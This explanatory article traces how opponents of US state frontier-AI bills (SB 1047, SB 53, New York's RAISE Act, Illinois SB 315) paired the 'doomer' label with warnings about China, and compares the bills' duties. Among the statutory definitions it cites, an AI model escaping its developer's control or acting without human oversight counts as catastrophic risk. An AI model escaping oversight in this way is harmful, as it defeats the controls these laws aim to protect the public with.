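# The "doomer" label and the claim that AI regulation hands the lead to China

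## What do the state frontier AI bills require, and what does "doomer" mean?

Since 2023, opponents of AI safety legislation in the United States have often called a bill's supporters "doomers", meaning people carried away by irrational fear, while also warning that the bill would let China overtake the United States in AI. Together, these charges make legislators who want safety rules look as if they are unwittingly helping China. The dispute has mostly been about state bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, especially SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The other three are law, though the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

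### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" began as internet slang in the 2000s, when people on forums about oil depletion used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a despondent young man. Writers on climate change also used it for people who think it is too late to stop the warming. Around 2023, it spread in arguments about AI as a name for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

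The "doomer" label covers people who agree on little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wants governments to stop it. Others put the chance at a few percent and work at the companies building the models. Some jokingly call themselves doomers. Most dislike the word, and they have a point, because in older slang a doomer is someone who has given up, which doesn't usually describe people who draft legislation.

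Opponents of the state bills apply "doomer" even more broadly, to legislators and advocates who only want companies to publish a safety plan and report serious accidents. The same rule can appeal to someone who fears extinction, someone who fears that a chatbot will help somebody make a nerve agent, or someone who simply thinks large companies should put their promises in writing. The harms that the statutes define are also much smaller than extinction. SB 53, whose final text GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful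 human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

### Whom the bills cover

All four bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but their second test differs. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required that the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (training further) a model already covered, if the extra training was large enough. SB 53 uses the size of the company instead. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains a model above that computing threshold still has to publish a short report at release and report critical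 incidents. A start-up that only builds a product on someone else's model falls outside all four bills.

New York rewrote its law after the governor signed it. The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a $100 million training-cost test much like SB 1047's. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The resulting text, the New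 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53.

Illinois also built on the California model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The whistleblower and penalty terms below come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, which predates the enacted text.

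| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed (New York) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26; separate test for distilled models | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| **Money threshold** | Over $100M in training compute | Over $500M yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $100M in training compute | Over $500M yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $500M yearly revenue for the main duties |
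| **Safety plan** | Written protocol before training; redacted copy public | Published framework | Written protocol before release; redacted copy public | Published framework | Published framework from 2028 |
| **Testing** | Assessment for critical harm before release; records that let others repeat the tests | Summary of the developer's own risk assessments, published by release | Testing procedure in the protocol; records that let others repeat the tests | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
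| **Limit on release** | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| **Shutdown capability** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
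| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Security of model weights** | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse | Framework describes the developer's practices | Protocol describes reasonable protections | Framework describes the developer's practices | Framework describes the developer's practices |
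| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1M per violation | $10M, then $30M | $1M, then $3M | $1M, then $3M |
| **Status, October 2026** | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025; replaced before taking effect | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| **Text** | California Legislature | GovBuddy | New York State Senate | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

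### From a standard of care to a duty to disclose

The largest change between 2024 and 2026 is in the rows on release and shutdown. SB 1047 set a standard for how safe a developer's conduct had to be. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against intruders, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and running of every copy under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, it could not release the model.

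"Reasonable care" is a familiar but vague idea in American law. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparable models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. This put a real burden on developers, because a company could follow its protocol completely and still lose in court if the court thought the protocol was not good enough. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

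Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records, after a campaign that featured both charges. He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and reports that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states.

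SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it uses outside testers, guards unreleased weights and handles risks from models it runs only internally. Each new model must come with a transparency report that summarises the company's risk assessments and their results. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

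The law leaves each company to decide in its own framework how much risk is too much, and the state can penalise the company for breaking its own rules or for making materially false statements about them. This makes published promises enforceable, but it requires little of a company that sets itself lax rules. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but said a statute was needed because not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

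New York's original RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047. It didn't include a shutdown requirement or audits, but it prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states' laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and has its own office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law.

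Illinois brought back the yearly audit. Neither the auditor nor the company can have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks only whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports. An auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its model still carried serious risks, as long as the company had described and handled those risks as its framework required.

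SB 53 imposes smaller penalties than SB 1047, along with lighter duties. SB 1047 tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training. The developer of a model at the $100 million threshold could owe $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and the developer of a billion-dollar model could owe ten times as much. That penalty applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also seek damages and a court order. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, according to BillTrack50's summary. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

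The disclosure laws define reportable theft of model weights more narrowly than the bill they replaced, though one might expect people worried about China to want a broader definition. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. SB 1047 counted their theft as a reportable incident whenever it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the original RAISE Act had a similar clause. SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it list theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American model and nobody was killed or injured, that clause would not require the developer to tell the state.

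### Licences, pauses and waiting periods

None of the four bills requires a licence, in the sense of an official's approval before a company trains or releases a model. The bills also don't pause training or impose a waiting period before release.

SB 1047 came closest to holding a model back. It required developers to make preparations before training started, which would have taken time, but it set no minimum period and didn't require an official to approve them. The developer judged whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could dispute that judgment in court, and a judge could in principle have ordered the company to keep a model off the market. The same was true of the original RAISE Act. SB 1047 also required the developer to describe when it would use the shutdown capability, but gave no state official control over it. The developer had up to 30 days after release to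 send the attorney general its formal statement of compliance. The Board of Frontier Models that the bill would have created would have approved regulations, such as updates to the compute threshold, but not individual models.

The timing rules in the three enacted laws are easier to meet. A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a model, so same-day publication is enough. It can put the required information in a system card, the technical document that large companies already tend to publish with a new model.

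New York and Illinois have a registration rule, which an opponent could fairly call the closest thing to a licence in any of these laws. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and the people officials can contact. It doesn't cover the model's capabilities or safety, and neither text lists a ground on which the agency could refuse it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's office may also consider adding reporting and publication requirements by regulation, but that clause gives it no power to approve a model.

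## How did opponents first combine the "doomer" charge with the China charge?

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put both charges into one essay in June 2023, when there was no state frontier bill to oppose. The week before, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had published a statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that compared the threat from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, as Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* noted. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. Later in June, Andreessen said on a podcast that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" and that he couldn't let people demand new laws in that mood without answering them, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen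 says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

### From moral panic to "We win, they lose"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) first described fear of AI as a moral panic, an alarm that spreads from person to person and outgrows its cause. He wrote that people had panicked in the same way about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He conceded that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. But he argued that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate, which makes the serious part harder to deal with.

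He then divided the people asking for regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", a comparison that economists draw from American Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining the country, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the ban because it removed their lawful competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely expect an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the banking reform of 2010, which reformers hoped would break up the "too big to fail" banks but which left them much larger. This part of the argument works even if the fear is justified, because bootleggers can use correct warnings to win support for rules that benefit them.

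On extinction, he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. He also complained that believers in the danger can't name a test that would prove them wrong. He suspected that some of them, who build AI themselves, like to dramatise the importance of their own work, and he said that professional safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". He said the movement had become a cult, and added AI examples in brackets to a Wikipedia definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will remake society.

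Andreessen used "doomer" for many people who don't expect extinction. Someone who worried about hate speech and misinformation from chatbots was "this kind of doomer", and people who expected mass unemployment were "automation-kills-jobs doomers". But he accepted one of the five risks he discussed, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thought existing law was enough, since making a bioweapon or hacking into the Pentagon is already a crime, and he wanted defenders to use AI too. SB 1047 was later written mostly to address help with weapons and cyberattacks, so a reader who agreed with his essay could have opposed the bill as unnecessary but would have had trouble calling those risks imaginary.

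Andreessen ended with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he concluded. He then combined the two charges, arguing that the West should not let "ungrounded panics" about killer AI, harmful AI, lost jobs and inequality put it on the defensive, and should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can". He took his slogan, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

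Andreessen's essay doesn't explain any further how fear would help China. He didn't estimate how far ahead American developers were or how much any particular rule would slow them, or consider whether they could keep the lead if a rule slowed them a little. He wanted open-source AI to spread without any regulatory barriers, and he argued that nobody could contain AI anyway because it is so easy to come by. That position is in tension with his goal of keeping America ahead, because Chinese developers can download open-source models too. He might have replied that American technology wins by being everywhere, and he did want it to dominate "ultimately inside China itself", but he didn't develop that argument.

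In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen had promised to judge the arguments on their merits but mostly called people names. Jacobs disagreed with the doomers, because he saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He also pointed out that if a paycheque makes someone's opinion suspect, so is the opinion of an investor who gets richer as AI succeeds.

Within days, Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, which relayed a CNBC report, condensed the essay's nearly 7,000 words into a headline that continued "Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance". The headline left out the bootleggers and the risk that Andreessen had accepted. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, instead led with the panic and left China until the end. Fortune (2023) followed up the next day with Andreessen's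 attack on "doomer" myths and his warning about the "thought police".

The China charge can also persuade people without any theory about doomers. In July 2023, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two very different conversations with the same person in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). In the first, he said, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. Once China comes up, the same person wants American technology companies to succeed and "beat the Chinese". The first conversation is not specific to AI safety, so bringing up China would presumably also help a company with any other trouble in Washington. Andreessen said he hoped people would start thinking beyond their own borders, and he may well have meant it, but he also gave a candid account of why an opponent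 of regulation would bring up China.

### The campaign against SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Andreessen Horowitz then launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm claimed on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". This line makes the China charge without mentioning the supposed fears of the bill's supporters.

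Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator run by Garry Tan, organised a letter from founders who warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that when someone posted a list of groups behind the bill with links to effective altruism, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things". Effective altruism is a movement whose donors have paid for much of the work on extinction risk from AI. Tan's reply is much milder than calling people a cult, but it also responds to the bill by pointing to who supports it.

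On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called the jail claim "a scare tactic" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made a wrong prediction in good faith would not commit it. He also rejected the claim that companies would leave California to escape the bill, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. He did not mention China or "doomers".

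a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He objected that Wiener had made the firm out to be "fearmongers", so by then each side had accused the other of spreading fear. The letter contains the China charge but not the fear charge. Ramaswamy called Wiener's wish to protect Californians "laudable" and spent most of his pages on start-ups, vague wording, criminal liability and open-source models. He also returned to Andreessen's point that existing law already forbids people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

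Ramaswamy wrote that Chinese companies "are rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens, and he cited a *New York Times* article from late July. He also warned that the bill could drive developers to other states and countries, "including China". His evidence for this warning was weaker. He cited federal orders that treat China as a security threat, but these have little to do with where American companies would go. His examples were Apple, HP and Tesla moving their headquarters or building major facilities in states such as Texas and North Carolina, and Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union. These are much better evidence that developers might move to other states than that they might move to China.

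Some of the firm's other claims about the bill were wrong. In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, Garrison Lovely and a co-author cite the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quoted the same definition in his August letter and complained that it was vague, which was a fairer objection. The legislature later changed the standard to "reasonable care". *Lies and deception* also acknowledges that there was a reasonable case against the bill and names two critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who had made it in good faith.

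The companies' behaviour in 2024 also didn't fit Andreessen's bootlegger theory very well, since it predicts that large developers will want safety rules that protect them from competition. When Transformer looked at public positions that summer, Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, Meta had "concerns", IBM opposed it outright, and no Big Tech company publicly supported it. OpenAI later opposed it too, although Altman's plea to Congress the year before had seemed to fit the theory much better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the bill came too early, and the company later judged that the amended version would probably do more good than harm.

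### Professors and members of Congress

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led Google Brain, told Goldman that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but that SB 1047 was not. He wanted the government to deal with harmful uses, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography. In those remarks he made neither the "doomer" charge nor the China charge. Goldman attributed the claim that the bill would let China take the lead to the bill's opponents in general, not to Ng.

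Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, also objected to the bill's effect on developers, writing in a *Fortune* opinion piece that its shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community". *Lies and deception* called this false, because downloaded copies were exempt, and noted that Li hadn't disclosed Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her AI company. The sentence it quotes from Li contains neither the "doomer" charge nor the China charge.

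Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, came closer to the fear charge. She complained in a letter to Wiener that the bill was "addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Though she called the existential risks hypothetical, she did not call the people who worried about them hysterical. She also wanted lawmakers to pay attention to several of the harms that Andreessen had dismissed as panic, so the two opposed the bill for nearly opposite reasons.

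Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom. They objected, among other things, that the bill tied companies to federal guidance that did not exist yet. The bill's supporters denied this. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and the representatives when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the representatives in its own letter.

### Wiener's complaint about "doomers"

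Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He complained that "certain opponents" regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" preoccupied with far-fetched threats out of *Terminator*. Whatever one thought of those threats, he wrote, the bill was about AI that helps people create new pathogens, or cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

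This answer defended the bill well because it focused on the one risk Andreessen had accepted, but it described the bill's supporters less completely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed SB 1047, and both have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement, also supported the bill. Opponents were therefore right that some supporters feared extinction, but that is little evidence of whether the duties in the bill were sensible.

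Wiener didn't mention China in this letter either, even though his opponents claimed on their campaign site that the bill would help China. He did appeal to national security, quoting former national security adviser Susan Rice on the danger of leaving such powerful technology entirely to private companies.

### The veto

By mid-September, 228 people had signed *Open Letter*, an online appeal to Newsom to veto the bill, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The letter focuses on open-source development, investment and small businesses. It makes neither charge, but both appear in personal messages that signers added below it. Travis Porco asked the governor to "ignore these doomsayers who have no evidence". Rahul Sood, who runs a start-up, asked, "Who would you rather win, China or America?", and Gary Bradski of the Open Source Vision Foundation wrote that "China wants to eat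 our lunch".

Ron Williams, the head of the AI company Kindo, made both charges in a single message. He called effective altruism a "cult", said the fears about AI had no factual basis, and claimed that the bill's goal was to hold back American technology "to the benefit of foreign powers". He also accused Wiener of working with "foreign actors" to write it. He gave no evidence and didn't name a country. His version is harsher than Andreessen's because it alleges a deliberate plot, while in Andreessen's, frightened people give China an advantage without meaning to. Combining the charges was also unusual in 2024, when the firm's website and lawyers mostly warned about China and the insults about doomers and cults came from individuals.

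After Newsom vetoed the bill, Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, called the fight a "winning crusade" for Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's loudest critics. *Lies and deception* reports that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

However, the governor used neither charge in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law ignoring them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He worried about curtailing innovation and noted how many of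 the world's leading AI companies are in California, but he did not mention China. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. We can't tell from the message whether the warnings about China influenced him in private.

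## Who has combined the two charges since 2025, and with what effect?

After the veto of SB 1047, technology companies and investors tried to stop state AI laws all at once by asking Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state law. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Over the next year and a half, President Trump's AI adviser, a new political fund and several conservative commentators kept warning about irrational fear, China, or both.

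### David Sacks

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, advised Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. On the podcast in May 2025, he said losing control of a superintelligent AI and losing jobs to AI were "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought people were hyping these worries far beyond the evidence and suspected that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

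In August 2025, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a long post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarised. He mainly disputed the forecast that one company's model would pull far ahead and dominate the rest. He noted that five American companies were competing closely, that open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that AI models still couldn't set their own objectives. The argument is substantive, but it addresses only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Close competition doesn't stop one of the companies' models from helping somebody make a weapon. Sacks also wrote that the competition "helps America win the AI race", but he didn't mention a state bill or claim that safety rules would help China.

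By October 2025, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules written to suit themselves. A doomer sincerely believes in the danger, while a fearmonger uses other people's belief in it, so the same person can't easily be both, although a movement can include people of each kind. In Andreessen's terms, Sacks had moved from calling his opponents Baptists to calling them bootleggers.

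At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried about a "fit of pessimism" in the West and also said that with 1,200 different state AI laws, "we could lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). His example of the pessimism was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers. He also cited a Stanford report in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The article calls the attitude he was criticising the "AI doomer mindset", but it doesn't quote him using the word "doomer" at Davos.

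The figure of 1,200 is much closer to the number of state AI bills than to the number of laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bills cover AI of every kind, so hardly any are specifically about frontier AI. Sacks did say "if", but his figure made the existing burden sound about nine times as large as CCIA's count of laws enacted that year.

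Sacks made the combined argument most fully in June 2026, after he left the White House. He told the television host Larry Kudlow that there was "almost like a moral panic" about AI and that America might overreact, "shoot ourselves in the foot" and hand the technology to China. He put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was criticizing the idea of an "FDA for AI", a federal agency that would approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. None of the four state frontier bills would create such an agency. Even if his warning is right about one, we can infer little from it about SB 53, which lets a company publish its safety report on the day it releases a model.

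In the same interview, Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon", so he didn't dismiss every warning about AI as panic. Days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The administration had stopped a release more abruptly than any of the state bills would have. Sacks presented the administration's side of the dispute over the order, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

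Sacks raised China again in August 2026, when Amodei and others proposed a body to test models before release. Freedom Bunker reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this". He also complained of regulatory capture. After the midterm elections in November, he predicted on *All-In* that Democrats would use federal approval of models to build "a surveillance and censorship state". He doesn't mention China in the remarks Freedom Bunker quotes from that episode.

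### The executive order against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). At the same time, the White House circulated a six-page draft executive order against those laws. Sacks would have a role in most of the agency work it called for, according to a summary seen by Axios (*White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*, 2025).

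The draft made the fear charge directly against SB 53, one of the frontier laws. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, it described the law as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, and blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting laws like those in California and Colorado. That wording is very close to what Sacks had written about Anthropic a month earlier, though this doesn't prove he wrote the draft. Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* called the draft "as much a political screed as a policy document".

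The "purely speculative" claim was already hard to defend, given what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about weapons and their own models, and it became harder to defend after Sacks himself compared a model to a cyber weapon.

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, after the attempt to put preemption into the defence bill had failed. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) omits the draft's attack on SB 53 and the phrase about a fear-based strategy. It argues instead that differing state laws are costly and that the United States is in a race with its adversaries. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws conflict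 with national policy. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard and, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), said the administration had to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until that standard existed.

Officials made the China charge at the signing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "It is pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Trump complained that a company had no chance if it needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", and he named California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. However, SB 53 doesn't require companies to get approval, and neither did the New York bill then awaiting the governor's signature. That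 month, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers.

California's government replied in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened laws protecting children and the elderly, and that California led the world in technology while having such laws. The second claim is a fair point against the view that any state regulation drives the industry away, but it is weaker evidence about SB 53, which was less than three months old at the time.

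### Leading the Future

Leading the Future aimed the China charge at a state frontier bill more directly than any other organisation. It is a network built around a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity.

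The group made only the China charge in its founding statement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and the people who supported them. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, also described "a vast force" trying to slow AI down, but they didn't call that force irrational or name a bill. Sacks was already criticising "AI doomers" by then, and the *Wall Street Journal* expected the group's positions to mostly match his.

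In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first opponent, Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was now running for Congress. In a statement published in Bellan (2025), *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Moffatt and Vlasto called the act "ideological", "uninformed" and "bureaucratic". They objected that it added to a "patchwork", the critics' word for many differing state laws that a company must obey at once. They also claimed that it would hold the United States back and "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", but they didn't accuse Bores of panic.

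Moffatt and Vlasto didn't identify a duty in the RAISE Act that would make American developers lose their lead. Much of their complaint was that a state had passed the act, and they asked for "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead. That objection wouldn't apply to a federal law with the same contents, so their statement works better as an argument about who should regulate AI than about whether safety plans and incident reports help China. Bores told journalists that he was working with lawmakers in other states to standardise their bills, and that Congress could tell the states to step aside once it had solved the problem.

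Vlasto came closer to the fear charge later that month. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was being used by effective altruism. He also asked who should control the development of AI: "The United States or China?" Weigel added, apparently in his own words rather than Vlasto's, that effective altruism "has nightmares about AI". Bores replied that the group was "searching for a boogeyman". Vlasto's question leaves out Bores's proposal, under which American companies would keep developing AI and obey some rules.

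Early in 2026, the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that "groups who want to open the door for China" to dominate AI would put the economy, children and communities at risk, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. This was a stronger accusation than Moffatt and Vlasto had made the previous November, because it was about people's motives rather than the RAISE Act's effect. Hunt didn't name the groups or offer evidence about their motives. The claim that China has covertly influenced supporters of regulation needs separate evidence.

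### The influencer campaign

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements on political issues without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). *Wired* reported that Build American AI was linked to a campaign that paid social media influencers (summarised in IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*).

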